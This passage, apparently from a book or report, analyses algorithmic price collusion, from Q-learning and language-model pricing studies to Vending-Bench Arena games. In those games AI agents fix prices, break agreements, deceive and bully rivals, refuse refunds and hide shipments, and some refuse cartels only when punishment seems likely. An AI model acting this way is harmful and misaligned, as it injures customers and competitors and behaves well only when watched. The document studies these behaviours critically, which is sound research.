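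All of these devices could also hold a cartel together. If "cooperate" means keeping prices high, two matching programs make the high price stable even if the companies never meet again and care nothing about future profits. A deposit that a company loses when it undercuts its rival would do the same. Cartels have been fragile partly because members can cheat without being sued, since courts don't enforce illegal agreements. A smart contract would collect the penalty from a cheating member without a court.

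The UN model law doesn't make a cartel agreement lawful when it is written in code. Its rules on validity leave other grounds for refusing enforcement in place, and a company can't escape the consequences of breaking the law by blaming its software. Visible code also has a drawback for a cartel, because each member must be able to read the program that punishes undercutting, and this gives investigators a document to look for.

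## How pricing software can keep prices high without any agreement

Automated companies may be able to keep their prices high through tacit collusion, which requires no contract. Experiments since 2020 have shown that pricing programs can arrive at high prices by themselves. Economists still disagree about why this happens and how common it is in real markets.

### When a high price lasts

Suppose three companies sell the same product. Each unit costs $1 to make, and customers buy 90 units a day from whoever is cheapest. All three charge $2 and share the customers equally, so each makes a profit of $30 a day. If one of them cuts its price to $1.99, it sells all 90 units and makes a profit of $89.10 that day. The other two then drop their prices to $1, and nobody makes a profit from then on.

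Let d be the weight that each company puts on the next day's profit, like δ in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Keeping the price at $2 is worth 30 + 30d + 30d² and so on, which adds up to 30/(1 − d). Undercutting is worth $89.10 once. The high price therefore lasts if

30/(1 − d) ≥ 89.10

which means that d must be at least about 0.66. More generally, suppose n equal sellers share a total profit of Π, and an undercutter can take nearly all of it once. The condition is then (Π/n)/(1 − d) ≥ Π, or

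d ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two sellers need a d of at least 0.5, and ten need 0.9.

The "day" in this example stands for the time rivals take to notice a price cut and respond. The faster they respond, the less the undercutter earns before the punishment starts, and the closer d is to 1. For example, suppose there is no interest and an even chance that the product will become obsolete within a year.

| Time rivals take to respond | d | Most sellers that could keep the price up |
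|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.50 | 2 |
| One month | 0.944 | 17 |
| One day | 0.998 | 527 |

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned in 2018 that pricing algorithms could stabilise collusion by punishing price cuts quickly, according to the review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021).

Nobody expects 527 companies to hold a price together, though. The condition shows only that undercutting would be unprofitable if everyone already charged $2 and expected undercutting to be punished. It doesn't explain how they would all settle on $2, when $1.50 would be just as stable. People usually agree on a price by talking, which is illegal and leaves evidence, whereas programs would have to settle on one by watching each other's prices.

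### Programs that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple programs can keep prices high without any agreement. It used Q-learning, in which a program starts with no knowledge of the market and learns from the profits it earns.

The program keeps a table. Each row is a situation, which here means the prices that both sellers charged in the previous round, and each column is a price that the program could charge next. Each cell contains an estimate of the total profit, present and future, from charging that price in that situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks one at random to see what happens, but it does this less and less often as time passes. After each round, it updates the cell it has just used:

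new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + d × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the program gives its latest experience. Suppose α is 0.15, the discount factor d is 0.9 and the old estimate is 10. The program earns 4, and the best estimate in the new situation is 10. The latest experience is worth 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13, so the new estimate is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 13 = 10.45. Because the new situation depends on what both sellers have just charged, the program can learn that a price cut brings high profit for one round and low profit for several rounds afterward.

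In the main experiment, two identical programs sold similar but not identical products. Each could choose among 15 prices, from a little below the competitive level to a little above the monopoly level. The competitive price is the one at which neither seller could gain by changing its price if they competed only once. Each program's table covered 15 prices in each of 15 × 15 situations, for a total of 3,375 cells. The programs could not communicate and had no instruction to collude. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and normally ended a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

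They measured the results with a profit index:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0% if the sellers compete fully and 100% if they earn as much as a perfect cartel. Across a wide range of settings for learning and experimentation, it was between 70% and 90%. The researchers then chose one setting for closer study and varied the market.

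| Market | Profit index |
|---|---|
| Two equal sellers | 85% |
| Three equal sellers | 64% |
| Four equal sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, one with half the other's costs | 76% |
| Two sellers with identical products | Over 77% |
| A seller that enters and leaves at random | Under 60% |
| Two sellers that care little about the future (d = 0.35) | 16% |

Calvano and colleagues note that tacit collusion in early laboratory experiments with people was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. The programs' results therefore stand out most in markets with more sellers.

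Programs could charge high prices without having learned to punish price cuts, so the researchers tested for punishment directly. They took pairs that had finished learning and forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both then returned to the old level, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money overall. After a small forced cut, both programs priced even lower in the next round before recovering. This further drop makes sense as a punishment and would not happen if prices were merely drifting back to their old level.

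### Whether this counts as collusion

At the middle of the range of settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years if each round lasted five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. They tested the second idea by giving trained programs new partners. The profit index fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to the old level. Advance training would therefore help a company, but its program would still need to adapt to its actual rivals.

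The simulated markets were also much simpler than real ones. Calvano and colleagues changed one feature at a time, while a real company might face new rivals, unequal costs and unpredictable demand at once. All the programs in these tests used the same learning method, which may have made coordination easier.

A more basic objection is that the programs may only appear to collude because they have failed to learn how to compete. In an earlier study that Calvano and colleagues discuss, programs with no memory and no concern for the future restricted supply even more than patient ones did. They could not have been punishing each other, so their high prices must have been a mistake. Hadfield and Koh cite research by Abada and Lambin suggesting that such programs experiment too little, and that forcing them to experiment more pushes prices towards the competitive level. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads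 and Who Collects*, describes another study, which found that the result depends on whether a program also learns from the profits it could have earned at other prices.

The forced price cuts are a good answer to the objection for Calvano and colleagues' own programs. So are the results for impatient and memoryless programs, whose profits were only slightly above the competitive level. But these results don't answer it for every learning program, and the objection is right that high prices can have different causes.

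How long a high price lasts depends partly on its cause. If prices are high because the pricing programs learned poorly, a company with better software can profit by undercutting its rivals. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, better software would have gained a company almost nothing, because the programs were already earning, on average, within 0.2% of the most they could have earned against their rival's strategy.

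### Language models that set prices

The objection about slow training doesn't apply to language models, because they can set sensible prices from the start. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

Their experiment put two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 into nearly the same market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each run lasted 300 rounds. The agents received up to 100 rounds of past prices, along with their own sales and profits, and wrote plans and insights for themselves to read in the next round. They were not told how demand depended on price, or that their rival was also a program. Their instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion.

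The researchers tested two versions of these instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one, they repeatedly told the agent not to do anything to "undermine profitability". In the other, they encouraged riskier experiments and noted that undercutting the competitor usually increases the number of units sold. Agents charged more than the competitive price of $1.47 under both versions. With the second version, they charged $1.69 on average, about halfway to the monopoly price of $1.92. With the first, they charged considerably more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and earned close to monopoly profits.

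The hint about lower prices did not give the agents new information, since agents with each version answered yes 20 times out of 20 when the researchers asked whether undercutting usually increases sales. The wording seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to. This makes the instructions hard to regulate, because a company could write either version in good faith. Asking the model would not help much either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

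Some of the agents' plans mentioned a wish to avoid price wars, so Fish and colleagues also tested whether such thoughts affected prices. They returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by about 5% of the difference between the monopoly price and cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The researchers also erased the agent's insights in both tests, so that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

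Fear of a price war is probably only part of the explanation. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans used the phrase "price war", and the agents punished price cuts only mildly. When a rival cut its price by ten cents, an agent with the first version of the instructions cut its own by about one cent in the next round, and an agent with the second version cut its price by even less.

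Fish and colleagues also tested the condition for a lasting high price by telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should lower d and make collusion harder. The average price hardly changed, from $1.689 to $1.685, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. The researchers suggest that any mention of the future, even an instruction to give it less weight, may lead a model to consider it more. The condition describes what a rational seller would do, so it may be a poor guide to what a language model does.

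### Newer models and mixed markets

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at its "high" reasoning setting, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The average price was $1.79. Profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, so better reasoning had not made the agents compete fully.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* tests whether this depends on which model sellers use and whether rivals use the same one. Lee took the cheapest model from each of four developers, set it to the least reasoning it allowed, and put four sellers in each market. Lee ran every combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

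| Models in the market | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

GPT-5 nano's score was negative because in most runs its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, not because it competed. This was worse for customers than a cartel would have been. Prices were also too high in four of the Gemini runs, where all the sellers happened to start at 3.00 and stayed there. They earned less than half of what they would have earned by competing, but described the situation in their notes as stable cooperation.

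Using different models did not reliably prevent high prices. The average index was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in uniform ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Which models were present mattered more. Markets that included Gemini, which always started at 3.00, tended to score higher than the average of the uniform markets for the same models. Markets that paired Claude with DeepSeek or GPT tended to score lower, because Claude started at 2.50 and cut its price when its rivals did. The market with one seller of each model was much closer to competition, which gives some hope for industries whose companies buy from many developers.

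In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices, but other models charged slightly less and took some of its customers. DeepSeek consistently earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and then GPT. Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 agents different instructions, and the agent with the lower price similarly earned more. A company therefore has a reason to replace an agent that holds its price high with one that slightly undercuts competitors, and if enough companies do this, the high price may not last.

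Lee's agents also seldom punished price cuts once the market had settled. After the first 30 rounds, Claude responded to a new undercut by lowering its price only 18% of the time, and Gemini only 22%. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others kept the monopoly price would have raised its profit that round from 0.20 to 0.34. Prices seem to have stayed high largely because no agent tried hard enough to undercut the others. This looks more like a failure to compete than the punishment that Calvano and colleagues observed, and a rival that tried harder to undercut could exploit it. Lee tested only cheap models that did little reasoning, so stronger agents might behave differently.

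The products in these experiments differed a little, so a company that undercut the others never took all the customers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that language models can also keep prices high when products are identical and the cheapest seller takes the whole market, as in the three-company example. Older learning programs often end up competing in such markets, although Calvano and colleagues' did not. The result depended on how the agents were set up, so an auditor who checked only the model and its instructions could miss the cause.

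It is less clear whether a company can prevent collusion by telling its agent not to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), such an instruction brought the prices of GPT-5-mini agents down to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to cost and below the competitive level. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a written ban on agents that chose how much of several products to supply and could collude by each leaving some products to the other. In 90 runs with three models, one of them GPT-5 Mini, the ban brought no reliable improvement, whereas penalties enforced from outside cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The two studies used different markets and different wording, and either difference could explain the disagreement. An instruction is easy to try, but a company would need to check that it works in its own market.

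### High prices without punishment

Some pricing software can raise prices even if no company ever punishes another. Suppose companies A and B sell similar products that cost nothing to make. Each sells this many units a day:

28 − 3 × its own price + 2 × its rival's price

If the companies set their prices at the same time, each charges $7 and earns $147. If they formed a cartel, each would charge $14 and earn $196.

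Now suppose A can change its price only once a week, while B's software responds within the hour. Whatever A charges, B soon switches to the price that earns B the most. If A stays at $7, so does B. If A raises its price to $8, B raises its own to $7.33. A earns more at $8 than at $7, because B's increase sends some customers back to A.

| | A's price | B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
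|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speed | $7.00 | $7.00 | $147 | $147 |
| B is faster | $8.00 | $7.33 | $149 | $161 |
| Cartel | $14.00 | $14.00 | $196 | $196 |

A company that changes its prices more slowly than its rival has little reason to cut them, because the rival would undercut it almost at once. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022) explains that the slower company accepts losing some customers in exchange for a higher price. Customers pay more at both companies, even though each is only doing what is best for itself at the time.

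Brown and MacKay (2023) developed this argument in full in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, after studying the prices of large online retailers. Their evidence to the UK's competition authority describes five American retailers, some of which changed prices weekly, some daily and some within an hour. The faster ones reacted to the slower ones and charged substantially less. Brown and MacKay warn that a fast algorithm may therefore look competitive while raising prices for everyone. The retailers' pricing fits their model but doesn't prove it, since the faster retailers might also have lower costs.

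Brown and MacKay, in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, show that a company that reprices faster than its rival can commit in advance to a pricing rule that makes a high price the rival's best short-term choice. Prices can then rise substantially even if the rival cares only about immediate profit and cannot collude. The faster company may earn more than its share of a cartel's profits. An automated company could easily use such a rule, since its agents can reprice at any hour and ordinary software can apply the rule.

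Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, go further with a model that has no speed differences, patience or punishment. Its two companies care only about current profit, and each uses past prices to estimate how its rival's price depends on its own. In the example with A and B, A's best price depends on this estimate. If A thinks B will charge $7 whatever A does, A's best price is $7. If A thinks B will match it dollar for dollar, A expects to sell 28 − p units at a price of p, so its best price is $14, which is the price a cartel would charge.

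Cho and Williams's companies usually charge about the competitive price, with small random changes. Occasionally, several of these changes happen to go in the same direction:

1. Both prices rise together by chance.
2. Each company's software concludes that the rival follows its price.
3. Raising the price now looks more profitable, so both companies raise it.
4. The joint rise seems to confirm the conclusion, and prices climb quickly towards the cartel level.
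5. Near that level the feedback stops, the prices no longer move together, and they gradually fall back.

This can happen again and again. To an outsider it would look like a cartel that keeps breaking down in price wars, though neither company has threatened or punished the other. These episodes are rare, and they disappear as the number of sellers grows. The model nevertheless shows that investigators can't infer collusion from a joint price rise alone and may need to examine the software. (Whether competition law covers such pricing at all is a separate question.)

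### Evidence from German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays.

They did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden and lasting changes in how each station set its prices, such as a jump in the number of price changes per day. Most of the changes they found came around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method.

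The researchers also had to consider that stations might have adopted the software because their margins were already changing. For example, a station that expected new housing nearby might have bought the software just before business improved. The researchers therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption at each station, because a decision made at headquarters is less likely to reflect conditions at one station. This method still works only if brands made no other changes that affected margins when they adopted the software.

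Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two stations, they rose only if both adopted the software, by 28% according to Assad's 2020 working paper. That percentage applies to the margin, not the pump price, so a station that makes 8 cents on a litre would make a little over 2 cents more.

These comparisons suggest the software wasn't merely better at judging what drivers would pay, since stations without competitors should then have gained too. The results also don't fit the argument about unequal speed very well, because by that argument one fast station facing a slow one should have been enough to raise prices.

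*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the field, interprets the study as showing that pricing algorithms can learn to collude tacitly. This is plausible, but the researchers could not observe what the software had learned. The stations' programs might have punished price cuts, failed to learn to compete, or followed rules that people had written. Rivals might also have bought their software from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's authors, describe in a shorter article how a shared supplier could help its customers coordinate.

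Petrol is also unusually easy to collude on because it is almost the same everywhere, and German stations' prices are public, so a rival can see a price cut almost immediately. The software in the study dates from before language models could set prices. The study is good evidence that automated pricing can raise margins when all the competitors in a small market use it, but it doesn't show how often agents like those tested by Lee and by Fish and colleagues would do the same in real markets.

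## Price-fixing and broken agreements among AI agents that can talk

The language models in Lee's and in Fish and colleagues' experiments could see their rivals' prices but could not send them messages. Automated companies would have to exchange messages to trade, and an agent that can email a competitor about spare stock can also email it about prices. Andon Labs has tested this in a version of its vending-machine simulation that lets rival agents write to each other. In several rounds during 2026, the agents agreed to fix prices, which is explicit collusion, and then often broke the agreements.

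### How Vending-Bench Arena works

Vending-Bench Arena uses the same simulated year as Vending-Bench 2, but several agents run machines at one location and compete for the same customers. They can email each other, trade goods and send payments. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs, so an agent can win a sale by charging a cent less. Each agent has instructions to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance at the end of the year.

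The agents trade under human names. In the July 2026 round, they knew that their rivals were AI models but not which ones. They could report a rival to the management, which never stepped in. Every report received the same automated reply, which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) quotes: "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon." An agent couldn't know at the start that cheating would have no consequences, but it could learn this by reporting a rival.

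### The first cartels

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 played against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 persuaded all three to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and then wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" The business magazine Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 told one rival it was coordinating with "Owen Johnson", the name GPT-5.2 was using. This is a sensible way to recruit, because a seller that raises its price alone loses its customers, and the risk looks smaller if another seller has already agreed.

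GPT-5.5 later made more money in the Arena than Claude Opus 4.7 and behaved much better. It quoted real competing prices to suppliers and refunded every customer who had bought a faulty item, while Opus 4.7 refunded none. But GPT-5.5 joined some price cartels.

Claude Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May, behaved better than recent Claude models but earned less. Andon Labs found none of the deception or bullying of competitors that it had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices and divided markets, though less often. In one game it considered whether a rival might report it, concluded that price coordination wasn't against the rules, and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". When another operator cut its prices, Opus 4.8 warned that it and a partner had much larger reserves and would win a price war.

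Opus 4.8 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but probably not because it behaved better. It charged far more for a Coke than its competitors and refused to lower the price even after sales had stopped. It had also done badly in the single-player test, where it had no rivals to collude with.

Andon Labs noticed that when Opus 4.8 did turn down a cartel, it seemed to do so to avoid punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. The two models might look equally honest under close supervision, but a model that refuses only to avoid punishment has no reason to refuse once it learns that nobody acts on reports.

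Claude Fable 5 followed in June. It played five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 proposed every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations, GPT-5.5 accepted none, and Fable 5 came last.

Andon Labs also ran Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in other internal business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least this wide would turn up about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which may explain part of the difference. Even allowing for that, its rate of emails about coordination was more than twice as high as Opus 4.8's.

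Fable 5's written reasoning about price-fixing was inconsistent. In one game it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act, not on how much harm it does. The refusal could also be explained by training that covered fraud more thoroughly than price-fixing.

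### The $2.15 agreement

The July round put GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated tourist street in San Francisco. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

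According to Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, Opus 5's water sales then fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol because it considered the move competitive rather than fraudulent. Opus 5 then lowered its price to $2.14, and Sol asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

Opus 5 next suggested that each operator sell different products, so that they would not need to trust each other on price. Sol wanted minimum prices on similar products instead. Opus 5 refused, saying this would violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, although agreements between competitors to divide up products can also violate that law. Later it offered to accept fixed prices and end the "penny war", but its private notes show that it meant to keep undercutting Sol on the most profitable items.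 Sol turned the offer down and reported it again.

Kimi K3 fared worst. It and Opus 5 made an agreement that Sol would not join, and Sol undercut them both. Opus 5 cut its prices at once but waited a week before telling Kimi K3 that it had broken the deal.

Over the whole round, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These totals don't show how likely each model was to keep an agreement, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games.

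Opus 5 broke the most agreements but did not earn the most money. Several press accounts, including TechRepublic's, suggest that it did because they treat $11,182, its average in the single-player test, as its result against competitors. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports the two scores separately.

| Round | Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
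| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | About $7,400 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000 |
| July | Kimi K3 | – | About $3,200 |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| September | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

Opus 5 also saved money by ignoring complaints. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over its six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, a difference of about $108 a game. Opus 5 still finished about $400 behind.

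None of the three models in the September round colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. But the models still treated suppliers and customers badly. GPT-6 Sol, which won three of the four games, kept goods that a supplier had never charged it for, Opus 5.5 refused refunds, and Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Grok 4.7 also lied to its rivals, so the absence of cartels doesn't mean that the operators could trust one another.

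### Why the agreements form and why they fail

In game theory, a price agreement in the Arena is cheap talk, because the messages cost nothing to send and bind nobody. Still, an email proposing $2.15 gives the agents a single price to coordinate on, which helps explain why they formed cartels so readily.

It does not give them a reason to keep their word. Suppose the cheapest seller again gets all 90 sales a day, as in the earlier example with three companies. At a cost of $1.50 a bottle, the daily profits are:

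| Prices | Sol's profit | Each rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | $19.50 | $19.50 |
| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $57.60 | $0 |
| All three charge $2.14 | $19.20 | $19.20 |
| All three charge $1.50 | $0 | $0 |

Sol triples its sales by giving up one cent per bottle, and gains $38.10 on the first day. It earns the most if its rivals believe in the minimum price and it undercuts them, so it would have made the same promise whether or not it meant to keep it. Its rivals therefore should not have treated the promise as evidence of what Sol would do.

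If the rivals only match the new price, as Opus 5 did, Sol earns 30 cents a day less than under the agreement, and it would take 127 days for these losses to cancel out the first day's gain. Matching is therefore a very weak punishment, and it leaves everyone with the same temptation to go to $2.13. If the rivals instead dropped their prices to $1.50 and kept them there, Sol would lose its gain within two days. But they would also make no profit, so Sol might reasonably doubt that they would do it.

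Opus 4.8's cartel, which came with a threat of a price war, lasted at least for a while. This fits the condition for stable collusion, but one example is not much evidence.

Arena agents also know when the game ends. With two days left, a seller earns $57.60 by undercutting and only $39 by keeping to the agreement, even if it expects a full price war to follow. So each seller should expect the agreement to collapse at that point. Keeping to it the day before then protects no later profits, so undercutting is more profitable that day too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back through the whole year to the first.

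This argument assumes that every agent reasons perfectly and expects the others to do so. It also doesn't fit the July round very well, because Sol broke the $2.15 agreement immediately, not near the end of the year. The quick profit from undercutting and the lack of any penalty explain Sol's decision better.

Unlike those in the Arena, real automated companies would normally have no fixed end date, which should make cartels easier to maintain. They would also keep their names from year to year, so a company that broke its word would find it harder to get another partner. However, a public reputation for keeping price agreements could attract investigators, and real cartel members risk heavy fines. Cartels between real companies could therefore be more or less stable than those in the Arena.

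### Auctions and divided markets

Agents can also collude in short, simple simulations. Lech Mazur, a developer who publishes tests of language models, placed models in a simulated auction and gave them an optional chat channel without telling them what to use it for. Leading models used it to coordinate their prices.

Inviting bids is a standard way to get a fair price, but comparing bids helps an automated company little if the suppliers have already agreed on what to charge. Reading the suppliers' messages might not reveal every such agreement, because agents could hide signals to each other in text that looks ordinary.

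Sellers can also divide the products among themselves, as Opus 5 suggested to Sol. Lin and three co-authors studied this in 2024 in Cournot markets, where each seller chooses how much to sell and the price falls as the total quantity rises. Suppose two companies can each sell two products that cost nothing to make, and the price of each product is $12 minus $1 for every unit on sale.

If the companies compete in both products, each sells 4 units of each product at $4, earning $16 per product, or $32 in total. If they divide the market, each sells 6 units of its own product at $6 and earns $36, which is $4 more. Customers pay 50% more per unit and buy fewer units.

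Lin and co-authors put language models in charge of companies in markets with several products. The models came to dominate particular products, although nobody had told them to collude. This specialisation is less clear evidence of wrongdoing than the Arena emails, in which agents proposed cartels outright. Companies also specialise for innocent reasons, such as having lower costs for one product, so an investigator would need to know whether a company stayed out of a market because it couldn't make money there or because it expected its rival to stay out of another market in return.

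Companies that divide a market are still tempted to cheat. In the example, a company that quietly sells 3 units of its rival's product earns an extra $9 if the rival doesn't react. But cheating is easier to see, because any sale of the other company's product breaks the agreement. A seller can't get around the deal the way Sol did, with a one-cent price cut.

### Useful cooperation in the same markets

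Competing vending-machine operators could help each other without harming customers. An operator with too much stock could sell some to another that had run out. Several could place a joint order to get a bulk discount, or tell each other which suppliers were honest. Such cooperation would keep more machines full and could lower costs.

Claude World describes Opus 4.6 reselling stock to GPT-5.2, which had run short, at mark-ups of 22% to 75%. Whether such a trade helps the buyer depends on the price. If a bottle cost the seller $1.50, a 22% mark-up brings the price to $1.83, and a buyer that charges customers $2.15 still makes 32 cents. A 75% mark-up brings it to $2.63, and the buyer would lose money unless it charged customers more than that.

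The lower price helps both operators and the customer who would otherwise have found an empty machine. The higher price could still be worth paying if the buyer can charge more, but it mostly benefits the seller. Neither sale is collusion, since the buyer can still set its own price.

Opus 5 went further and started a wholesale business on its own initiative. Competitors could have bought goods from it for less, in an arrangement close to shared supply, but Сизов reports that Opus 5 offered its large discounts only to operators who charged the retail prices it wanted. This made the wholesale business another way of fixing prices. Sol refused the offer and reported it. Fable 5 similarly planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer and then dictate its prices.

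Honest referral fared worse, and Opus 4.6 steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers, according to Futurism. Agents that compete for the same customers have a reason to do this, because a rival with lower costs can charge less. Operators on different streets would have much less reason to mislead each other, so the Arena probably understates how willing agents would be to share information. Most trade between automated companies would be between buyers and suppliers, who gain from each other's success more often than direct competitors do.

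Cooperation can also fail without any bad intent. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents, beginning with a supply chain. Many of the businesses went bankrupt because of ordinary coordination failures. The pressure to recover losses could then change which tools the agents chose, and the options available to them were often harmful, such as dealings on the dark web. If this carries over to real companies, reliable deliveries and clear orders would also reduce the pressure to cheat.

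### What the simulations can show

One objection to all the Arena results is that the agents did what they were told. It is unsurprising that agents form a cartel when they are told to do whatever it takes to make money and are penalised for nothing. A real company would presumably tell its agents to obey the law.

But the instruction cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 had the same goal in its games against Fable 5 and accepted none of Fable 5's invitations, and Opus 5.5 turned down collusion about thirty times. The models evidently differ on what such an instruction permits. Repeating the games with an explicit ban on price-fixing would help. TechRepublic recommends that companies include such limits in their agents' instructions, and mentions a test of AI managers in which a clear rule against coercion reduced the worst behavior in every model. However, experiments on telling agents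 not to collude have had mixed results.

The agents also knew, or at least suspected, that they were in a simulation. Decent people bluff and betray each other in board games such as Diplomacy, and few people would conclude that they would do so at work. On this view, Sol's one-cent price cut shows only that it plays a game well when no real person can lose money.

Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs accepts that the models knew about the simulation but doesn't think this makes their conduct harmless. According to Сизов, Petersson argued that people trust a video-game player to know what is real, but that it is less clear whether AI models can tell the difference. Players of a game like Diplomacy also agree beforehand that lying is allowed, but no Arena instruction told the agents it was. Some people in the agents' place would probably have behaved honestly even though the money was imaginary.

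Petersson's reply gives good reason not to dismiss the results, but it doesn't show that the models would act the same way in a real shop. A model that suspects it is in a simulation can behave worse or better than it otherwise would. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation, while Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it thought the simulation might punish it. The Arena's collusion rates could therefore be higher or lower than those in real business, and finding out would require tests that the agents could not distinguish from ordinary work.

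The Arena records also rest on few games: five for Fable 5, six for Opus 5 and four for Opus 5.5. A model with a 40% chance of colluding in any one game would still get through four games without colluding about 13% of the time. The thirty refusals make Opus 5.5's record more convincing than the four games alone, but different rivals might have made it more tempting offers. Each round used a new combination of models, so a change in a model's behavior between rounds may come from its opponents as much as from the model itself.

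Anthropic's own assessment of Opus 5 sounds much more favorable than Andon Labs' account. Anthropic calls it "our most aligned model to date" on its automated behavioral audit, where it scored better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on various measures. According to TechFeed, Anthropic also reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Andon Labs published its account of the eleven broken agreements five days later.

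Both findings may be correct. TechFeed points out that the audit and the Arena measure behavior under different conditions, and that the Arena combines a profit motive, competitors and weak supervision over a long period. A model that behaves well in 99% of an audit's scenarios could still collude in every Arena game if those games resemble the other 1%. Neither organisation is neutral, since Anthropic sells the model and Andon Labs sells tests for problems of this kind.

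Knudsen (2026) reports in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* that Anthropic also found price-fixing and sabotage when it tested how well AI agents cooperate. An owner who wants an AI to set prices should therefore give more weight to tests with rivals and money at stake than to a good average score on a general audit.

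## Who owns an automated company and who pays for the harm it does

When an automated company's agents do damage, the company owes compensation, but limited liability normally means that victims can collect only what the company owns. This problem is much older than AI, but it may get worse with companies that have no human managers and can copy their whole workforce. In 2026, officials in Delaware and the government of Argentina each proposed a new type of company for AI to run.

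### Why a company with little to lose takes too little care

Suppose an automated company sells software to hospitals. It has $1 million and no insurance, and each year there is a 2% chance that a fault in its software will cause $10 million of harm. It could cut the chance to 1% by spending $50,000 a year on better testing.

| | Without the testing | With the testing | Saving |
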